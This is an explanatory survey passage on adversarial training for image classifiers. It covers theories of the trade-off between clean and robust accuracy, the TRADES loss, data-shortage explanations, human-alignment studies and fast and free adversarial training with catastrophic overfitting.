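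Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection. They pointed out that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the networks in use may still rely on brittle features and lose accuracy when adversarial training removes them. That is plausible, but it concerns particular networks, whereas the theorem covers all classifiers. They also reported that adversarially trained networks respond to patterns a person would recognise, a claim that later work examined.

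The model assumes thousands of weak features with independent noise, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together, so averaging them removes less noise. A network could compute other weak features from the pixels, but nobody has shown that their noise is independent or that an attacker could shift them all at once.

One prediction of the model clearly fails on CIFAR-10. In the model, adversarial training leads to equal clean and robust accuracy, because the classifier drops every feature the attacker can reverse. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 had 79.57% accuracy on clean images and 41.93% under attack. An attacker could still change its prediction on nearly half of the images it classified correctly, so the network had kept many exploitable features, which the model does not explain.

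*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar theorem for networks that learn a task from examples supplied with the input. For classes with normally distributed features, adversarial training lowers these networks' clean accuracy by a constant amount in some cases and not at all in others, even with unlimited data. Whether the trade-off appears depends on the distribution, so it is hard to draw conclusions about photographs from any one simple model.

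### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, approached the trade-off by dividing a classifier's errors under attack into two groups. Some images are wrong before the attacker does anything, and their share is the natural error. Others are right at first but lie within ε of the decision boundary, so the attacker can push them across. Their share is the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so

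robust error = natural error + boundary error

Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with standard training had a natural error of 7.80% and, at 8/255, a boundary error of 92.20%, which add up to a robust error of 100%. Adversarial training raised the natural error to 20.43% but reduced the boundary error to 37.64%, for a robust error of 58.07%.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show that a trade-off exists. To show one, Zhang and colleagues used an example with a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divided this range into intervals of length ε and gave them alternating labels. If ε is 0.1, every x from 0 to 0.1 has the label −1, every x from 0.1 to 0.2 has +1, and so on.

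| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the intervals exactly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The classifier that follows the intervals makes no errors on clean inputs, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within 0.1 of an interval with the other label. A classifier that always predicts +1 is useless, but its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible. No classifier can do better because a point x and the point x + 0.1 have opposite labels and the attacker can turn each into the other, so a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of them.

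This example proves that the most accurate classifier can have no robustness at all. It does so by violating the assumption that justified using the l-infinity ball, which is that changes within the ball don't change the correct answer. Here a change of 0.1 turns one class into the other. The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues has a milder form of the same fault, because after the attack the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class.

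*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between images with different labels in four datasets. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, the distance was three to seven times the usual perturbation radius, so a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust on those images must exist. This is strong evidence that the interval example is a poor model of real image data.

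The distances between images in a dataset are weaker evidence against the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because they cannot rule out a trade-off for images outside the dataset. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from their model typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the attacker moves each feature by only 0.06. A sample from their model would therefore also look well separated, but the trade-off would still hold for new inputs.

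### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues' practical contribution was TRADES, a training method whose loss has separate terms for natural error and boundary error. In the simplest case, with two classes, the network computes a score f(x) whose sign determines the predicted class. If the prediction changes somewhere in the ball around x, then f(x)f(x′) is negative or zero for some point x′ in the ball.

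Counting such images is no use for training, because the count stays flat until an answer flips and so has no helpful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced the count with a smoother function φ, which is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative and falls as the argument grows. The hinge loss, max(1 − a, 0), is one example. The average of the largest φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) in each ball is then at least as large as the boundary error, for any positive λ. This leads to their main theorem:

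robust error − lowest possible natural error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess clean loss) + E[max over x′ in the ball of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ)]

The excess clean loss is the amount by which the average φ(f(x)y) exceeds its minimum. The function ψ⁻¹ converts this excess into a share of errors, though for the hinge loss it leaves the value unchanged.

The theorem holds for every distribution and every classifier. A companion theorem shows that the bound is nearly exact for some distributions, so no tighter bound holds for every distribution. It may still be loose for a given dataset. Zhang and colleagues checked it on MNIST's 1s and 3s at a radius of 0.1 and found that the two sides differed by less than 0.7 percentage points, but this is an easy task on which the network kept over 99% robust accuracy.

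For more than two classes, people usually write the loss as

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL(P(x) ‖ P(x′))

Here P(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and β is 1/λ.

L(θ, x, y) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean picture. It pulls the network's answer towards the correct label.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of Pᵢ(x) log(Pᵢ(x)/Pᵢ(x′)). It is zero when the two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. It penalises any change in the prediction within the ball, whether or not the prediction was right. Because it does not use the label, it can also be applied to unlabelled images, as later researchers did.

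To find the maximum, Zhang and colleagues used PGD to search for the image whose prediction differs most from the clean image's, instead of the image with the highest loss for the correct label. The attack starts from x plus a little random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x.

The weight β sets how heavily TRADES penalizes inconsistency between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a clean image of the first class, and the worst perturbation changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The clean loss is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.21. A network that always gave each class a third would have a clean loss of 1.10 and a divergence of zero. With β at 1, the first network has the lower total, 0.57 against 1.10. With β at 6, its total rises to 1.61, and the constant network's is lower.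 Real training can find a better network than either. As β approaches zero, TRADES becomes standard training, and a very large β pushes the network towards a constant answer. In the interval example, these extremes produce the two classifiers in the table.

PGD training has no such setting. Goodfellow and colleagues' mixed loss had one, but it compared both pictures with the label.

The theorem motivates this loss but does not guarantee anything about a network trained with it. Zhang and colleagues left out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity, extended the loss from two classes to many, and used an attack that may not find the true maximum. They call the resulting algorithm a heuristic.

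### What the weight did on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 with ten values of β, and a wide residual network with two values. Each attack in the table is PGD with 20 steps.

| Network | β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
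| ResNet-18 | 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |
| Wide network | 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| Wide network | 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The trade-off gets worse as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised its robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

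A wide network with standard training had 95.29% clean accuracy. TRADES lowered this by 6.7 points at the lower weight and 10.4 at the higher one. A weight of 6 became the usual choice on CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, uses it for comparison.

These figures show the trade-off for one method and two networks, but they are not upper limits. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench ranking, the leading CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than in any row of the table.

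TRADES also looked better than PGD training. Zhang and colleagues listed Mądry and colleagues' network at 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy, and their own wide network with β set to 1 beat it on both. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the TRADES results by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The network with β set to 1 had 70.14% accuracy against perturbations computed on a PGD-trained network, so the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be. TRADES also won the defence track of a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which other entrants' programs attacked the networks and could see only the labels they returned. The attackers needed perturbations with an l2 length 11.41% greater on average than against the runner-up.

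Part of TRADES's lead over PGD training came from early stopping. According to the notes to *robust overfitting*, a later code release, PGD training matches or slightly outperforms TRADES when stopped early, and the published TRADES results also relied on early stopping. This weakens the original comparison's evidence that a separate consistency term makes a network more robust. TRADES does clearly offer a way to choose a point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

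TRADES needs care at the low end of that range because it sometimes produces gradient masking, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained two CIFAR-100 networks with β at 3 that differed only in their random seed. One had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack found most of the errors that PGD had missed.

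Li and colleagues suspect that the consistency term caused the bad runs. It penalizes the network for giving different answers on a clean image and its attacked version, so the network can lower its loss by making the attack fail. In the bad runs, accuracy on the attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the clean ones, much as it did with label leaking.

Instability depended heavily on the weight β. They trained 30 networks at each weight, across three batch sizes, and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. All 30 runs were unstable with β at 1, 17 with β at 3, and one with β at 6. Zhang and colleagues had used a learning rate and batch size at which every run with β at 1 was unstable. They trained on CIFAR-10, where the problem is less common, but the attacks they report at low weights all use gradients,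 either from the network itself or from another network, so some of those robust accuracies may be too high.

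## From 2018: Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that clean and robust accuracy conflict in one artificial problem, no matter how much training data the classifier has. That problem may be a poor model of photographs, so researchers have looked for other reasons why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They have blamed the size of the training sets, the patterns that networks rely on, the training method and the definition of robustness.

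### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples a learner needs before it can be robust. They studied two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, whose inputs are lists of d numbers:

x = yθ* + σ × (independent normal noise)

θ* is a fixed list that the learner does not know, with entries of about 1 in size, and σ sets the amount of noise. The best classifier answers with the sign of θ*·x. A learner can estimate θ* by averaging yx over its n examples, which gives a list of weights w, and then answer with the sign of w·x.

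When σ is no larger than a constant times the fourth root of d, a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. To be robust at radius ε, this learner needs about ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learner has an expected robust error of nearly one half, about the same as always giving the same answer.

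Suppose d is 3,072 (as for a CIFAR-10 image), every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, σ is 3.7 and ε is 0.5. Trained on one example, the averaging learner correctly classifies over 99.9% of clean inputs but only about 2% of attacked ones. Trained on ten examples, it correctly classifies over 99.9% of both.

The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On a clean input this hardly matters, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input and their products largely cancel. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, so every noisy weight adds to the damage. The average absolute weight is about 3.1 after one example and 1.3 after ten, compared with a true value of 1.

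The proof for all learners uses an attack that does not require knowing the classifier. The attacker computes a best estimate z of θ* from the n training examples, subtracts z from inputs of class +1, and adds it to inputs of class −1. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples, so any classifier trained on them is wrong half the time. The attack stays within the ball if no entry of z exceeds ε, which is likely when examples are few.

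A second model explains why MNIST is easier. Every entry of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the corresponding entry of its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But thresholding the input at zero undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this first needs only one example to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues then built a fixed thresholding layer into MNIST networks, and the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

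They also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped rising at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images. The network was therefore large enough to be robust on the images it had seen, but its robustness generalised poorly to new ones.

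This is good evidence that robustness needs more data, but it mainly explains why robust accuracy is low. It does not explain why clean accuracy falls.

### How correct examples can raise the clean error

Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels to the training data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding such examples can reduce accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. They studied noiseless linear regression, in which the true value of an input x is θ*·x. The model has more weights than examples, so many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and training selects the one with the smallest l2 norm.

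Let the true weights θ* be (1, 0, 1). From the single example (0, 0, 1), whose true value is 1, the learner picks the weights (0, 0, 1). If the example (1, 1, 0), whose true value is also 1, is added, the shortest weight vector that fits both is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct by chance, is now wrong. If ordinary inputs have variance 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

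The error rose even though the extra example had exactly the right label. The preference for weight vectors with a small norm spread the correction over both weights, and the second weight matters more on ordinary inputs. This cannot happen once the examples cover every direction, so the trade-off disappears with enough data.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and PGD training shrank as they added labelled images. They also analysed robust self-training, in which a standard classifier labels extra inputs and a robust classifier then trains on them along with the original data. In their regression problem, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method's clean error is never higher than the standard predictor's, and its robust error equals its clean error. With 500,000 unlabelled images, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD training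 on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 91.8%. Standard training with the same extra images reached 96.4%, so the gap narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, a gain in accuracy that turned into a loss as they added images. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (2020) also argues that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard models. An analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, could reconcile the two trends. It found that when attackers are weak, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. When attackers are strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. The two experiments may have covered different parts of this rise and fall, but Min and colleagues had tested their account only on simulated data.

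### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. These patterns, which they called non-robust features, correspond to the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem.

Their main experiment builds a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

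1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as cat.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes a standard network answer "cat".
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and test it on clean images with their proper labels.

The second network classified clean images far better than chance. It could not have learned to do so from the visible dog, because the new labels were random with respect to what the pictures showed. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats, not just quirks of the first network.

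In a variant, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible content also predicted the training label, but in a way that would mislead a network on clean images. The networks still learned something that carried over to clean images. Ilyas and colleagues also made the reverse kind of dataset, which kept mainly the features used by a robust network. Standard training on that dataset produced some robustness.

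This supports Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that networks lose accuracy when adversarial training removes such patterns. But the experiment shows only that a network can use them when it has nothing better. It does not measure how much accuracy a network would lose if it had to classify photographs by their robust patterns alone, which is what matters for the trade-off.

Later work also questioned how general the result is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some perturbations add or remove features of the data, but argues that others, which it calls "adversarial bugs", exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The relabelling experiment cannot rule these out, because the second network can learn from the useful perturbations and ignore the rest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that truly useful features should also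 support good general-purpose representations, and concludes that non-robust features are not real features in this sense.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, robust and fragile features are entangled, and adversarial training may weaken useful evidence along with the fragile parts.

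### A robust classifier exists, but can training find it?

For two classes that lie as far apart as those measured in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, one can write down a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart in l-infinity distance, and let

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest −1 image − distance from x to the nearest +1 image) / 2r

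The classifier answers with the sign of f. An image of class +1 is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so f is at least 1. A perturbation of size ε changes each distance by at most ε, so it lowers f by at most ε/r. If the classes are 3ε apart, r is 1.5ε and f remains at least one third. The same reasoning applies to the other class. If this separation holds for all images of the two classes, the classifier is never wrong, with or without an attack.

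This f measures distances to every image that could belong to a class, but a learner has only a sample of those images. If f measures distances to the training images instead, a new photograph of a dog may well be closer to one of a truck than to any of a dog, because two dogs in different poses share few pixel values. So the formula does not help to classify new images, even though the data are well separated.

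Schmidt and colleagues prove the same point for their first model. In that model, the sign of θ*·x is an accurate and robust classifier, but no method can find such a classifier from too few examples. Even with plenty of data, training may fail for other reasons. Schmidt and colleagues mention an artificial problem by Gilmer and colleagues on which large networks did not become robust, although it has only one degree of freedom. They suspect that the type of network was the cause, because such a simple problem should not require much data.

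If the separation also holds for new images, the loss in accuracy must come from limited data, from the networks and how people train them, or from both.

### Is the definition of robustness wrong?

The usual definition of robustness assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the ball. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes two opposite faults. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the content of the picture does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the content changes. Training a network to ignore all changes within a large ball, such as one of radius 32/255 on CIFAR-10, corrects excessive sensitivity but risks making the network too invariant.

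*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) redefines robust error so that it no longer conflicts with accuracy. The usual robust error compares the network's prediction at the attacked point x′ with the correct answer at the original point x, while the proposed error, SCORE, compares it with the correct answer at x′. In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating intervals, the classifier that follows the intervals exactly has a robust error of 100% under the usual definition and zero under SCORE. Under SCORE, a network that matched the true probabilities everywhere would be the best possible on both clean and attacked inputs.

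The new definition solves the interval example, but it probably matters little for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. People see the same object throughout that ball, so the correct answers at x and x′ nearly always agree, and so do the two definitions. The paper reports that a trade-off remains in practice and attributes it to limited data, citing Schmidt and colleagues. It also reports that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the training loss with a squared error eased the trade-off. This is a useful improvement in training but weak evidence that the old definition caused the trade-off.

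A different proposal drops the worst case altogether. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network still gives the right label after random noise, instead of a deliberate attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on it and derive a training method from the bound. They state the bound with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but most of the terms cancel, and it implies

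probability of an error under noise ≤ (average loss under noise) / ln 2

This holds because every misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2.

Following the bound literally would mean training on random noise, which Goodfellow and colleagues had found to give almost no protection against FGSM. The practical method instead searches for adversarial examples with noisy gradient steps and gives slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the largest amount of noise tested.

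| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.75% | 0.00% | 16.36% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |

The new method gained 3.6 points of probabilistic robustness over PGD training and lost 13.3 points of accuracy under PGD attack. Its clean accuracy was within two points of PGD training's in all four combinations of network and dataset that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir tested, so aiming for less robustness did not recover the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. But their networks still trained on adversarial examples, and a method that aimed only at robustness to random noise might lose less.

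### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) that networks are fragile because they accept far too many images as members of each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

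They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal directions,

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Samples that vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 100. The ratio is about 10 for real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for a standard network's samples. On ImageNet, it is about 20 for real photographs and over 130,000 for a standard network's samples. CLIP's samples for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both had ratios above 135,000.

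Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images than people do. A set that fills nearly the whole space must come close to every image, and this would explain why a picture of a dog always has a "cat" nearby. They derived a formula for a simplified case in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D:

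average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. As d grows, the first term shrinks, and the distance from a random image to the set falls.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from other images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and Salvatore and colleagues found the same trends on ImageNet. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. Nearly all the samples looked like noise. The exceptions came from the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest ratios. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses (ratio 140), dogs (133) and deer (80).

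These correlations are striking, but they are weaker evidence of causation than the theory requires, because fragility could produce the high participation ratio instead of the other way round. The search starts from random noise, whose ratio is already close to the maximum. In a fragile network, a tiny change is enough for the noise to be confidently classified as a cat, so the search stops almost where it started and the samples are still noise. In a robust network, the search has to travel farther, and the samples acquire more structure.

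The word "dimension" is also misleading here. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so every accepted image is surrounded by a small region of accepted images that extends in all 3,072 directions. This is true of any network, however robust, and of people, who still recognise a cat after any small change to its pixels. No training method could or should make the set itself 20-dimensional, but the participation ratio can still be low because it measures how evenly the samples vary across directions.

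The ellipsoid formula also gives distances too large to match real attacks. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the average squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional sets to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, but a perturbation of 8/255 has a squared l2 length of at most 3. The distances measured for real fragile networks are much smaller than those simulated, so something other than the number of dimensions must bring the set so close.

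Salvatore and colleagues usefully describe what robust training changes, and they show that the change is only partial. Their theory concerns robust accuracy, however, and does not predict how much clean accuracy a network must lose.

### Do robust networks see more as people do?

Tsipras and colleagues argued that adversarial training has a benefit that might make up for the lost accuracy. People ignore changes within the ball, so a network trained to ignore them should rely on the same things people do. As evidence, they displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a change would affect the loss most. The gradients of robust networks followed shapes in the picture much more closely than those of standard networks. Robust networks also produced smooth transitions from one class to another, similar to those made by image generators.

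Those were mainly judgements about how pictures looked. Golan and colleagues later tested people directly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using images designed to make two networks give different classifications. When only one network was robust, people tended to choose its classification. When both were robust, people often could not recognise the images.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, repeated this kind of test with ImageNet networks and images that people could classify. They chose four networks trained at 4/255, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, such as lion and race car, a search program adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, to find an image that one network would confidently assign to the first class and the other to the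 second. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes, so ten people judged each image.

| Whose answers | Agreement with a participant's choice |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on images made to split them from another network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with two of the other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 67.3% on average |
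| Another participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The result in the first row is less damning than it looks. The two networks always disagreed and participants had only two choices, so every choice matched exactly one network, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. Reznik and colleagues reply that a single network could still have scored well, and they show by simulation that one with human-like judgements would have matched people about 86% of the time. The result therefore shows that none of the four was noticeably closer to people's judgements than the others.

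The 17 other networks are better evidence, because the search did not target them. They matched individual participants 14 points less often than participants matched each other. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match participants more often, although 17 networks are too few to detect a weak relationship.

The results of Reznik and colleagues contradict the claim that a robust network sorts images as people do. Robust networks could still be closer to human vision than standard networks, which the researchers didn't test. Adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images, and most of the generated images are not close to those.

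### What each explanation predicts

Changing the radius would do little to separate these explanations, since most of them predict a greater loss at a larger radius. Adding data is a better test, because only the explanation based on a shortage of data predicts that the loss will disappear without a change of method or definition. The entries below concern the loss of clean accuracy unless noted. Most are inferences from the arguments, not measured results.

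| Explanation | More training data | Larger networks | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The loss eventually disappears, perhaps after growing at first | Little help without more data | The data needed for robustness grow roughly with ε² |
| Useful but fragile patterns | The loss remains if robust patterns alone identify the class less well | The loss shrinks only if the network finds new robust patterns | The loss grows as an attacker can reverse more patterns |
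| Training method | The loss remains until the method improves | The loss may shrink if size was part of the problem | No loss is necessary until balls around different classes meet |
| Definition of robustness | The loss remains | The loss remains | Little loss while the correct answer is constant in the ball, and more beyond that |
| Exponential misalignment | Robust accuracy rises only if the accepted sets shrink towards real images | The same | Robustness requires the accepted sets to lie farther from other images |

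## 2019–2021: The cost of training and two kinds of overfitting

More data and larger networks might reduce the loss in clean accuracy, but both lengthen training, and PGD training was already slow. A standard weight update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. Each attack step adds another of each, so an update takes 8 of each with a 7-step attack and 11 of each with a 10-step attack.

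*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes with standard training and 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, with 7-step PGD training. Most laboratories lacked the resources for adversarial training on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues had used 128 graphics processors (GPUs) to train an ImageNet network against a 30-step attack, which required 31 passes per update.

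### Free adversarial training

PGD training runs separate backward passes for the pictures and for the weights. The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues gets both gradients from the same pass:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of pictures, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the pictures.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the picture gradient, and clip it to the ball.
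4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then start the next batch from the perturbation left over from this one.

Each update takes one forward and one backward pass, as in standard training. Dividing the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m keeps the total number of updates the same. The attack is cruder than PGD because each step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and each new batch starts from a perturbation made for other images.

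The number of repeats shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two repeats gave 91.45% clean accuracy and 33.41% under PGD, while eight gave 85.96% and 46.33%. Both accuracies were lower with ten repeats than with eight.

On ImageNet at 2/255, free training with four repeats reached 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% under PGD after about two days on four GPUs. Standard training reached 76.0% clean accuracy and almost zero under PGD. At 4/255, free training was less accurate than two-step PGD training on both clean images (60.2% against 64.1%) and adversarial ones (31.8% against 36.3%), but the PGD training took 3.5 times as long.

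### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training works because its attack doesn't start from the clean picture. They went back to FGSM and added a random start δ₀, with each value drawn between −ε and ε:

δ = Clip(δ₀ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)))

The step size α is 1.25ε, or 10/255 at a radius of 8/255. Each update takes two forward and backward passes. Tramèr and colleagues had already put a random move before an FGSM step, but both their random move and their step were half as large. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, their version averaged 35% robust accuracy over ten runs and varied widely between runs, while the new version reached 86%.

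Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from a competition for fast standard training. They used a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises steadily and then falls to zero, which cuts training from hundreds of epochs to tens, and they did part of the computation in 16-bit arithmetic. In the table, the long runs are from Shafahi and colleagues and the short ones are from Wong and colleagues, who used a smaller network, different hardware and a stronger PGD test.

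| Network and schedule | Training | Passes per update | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, long | Standard | 1 | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Wide network, long | Free, 8 repeats | 1 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Wide network, long | PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |
| ResNet-18, short | Fast | 2 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| ResNet-18, short | Free, 8 repeats | 1 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
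| ResNet-18, short | PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues found that PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than fast training on the same short schedule, which doesn't quite support their claim that fast training is as effective. They also report that fast training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took over 80 hours. Most of that difference comes from changes to the schedule and arithmetic and from using a smaller network, since PGD training with the same changes needed only 17 minutes to reach 45%.

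On ImageNet, fast training took 12 hours on four GPUs, and free training took 52. Their robust accuracy at 2/255 was nearly the same (43.4% and 43.3%), but clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower with fast training. At 4/255 it was 5 points lower.

FGSM training had previously produced networks that only appeared robust, so Wong and colleagues also ran a verifier on small MNIST networks. At a radius of 0.1, it proved robust accuracy of 96.8% after fast training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness was real at least on MNIST.

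### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast training is sensitive to its settings. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the clean image or used a step size of 16/255, the trained CIFAR-10 network had 0.00% accuracy under PGD attack. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one FGSM training run at 8/255. The training worked for about 22 epochs. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

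FGSM always finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the ball. To measure how close the gradient is to constant, Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch. This is the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found after one-step training on ImageNet.

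They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Slight noise in the image switched on many of its ReLU units, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine similarity from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

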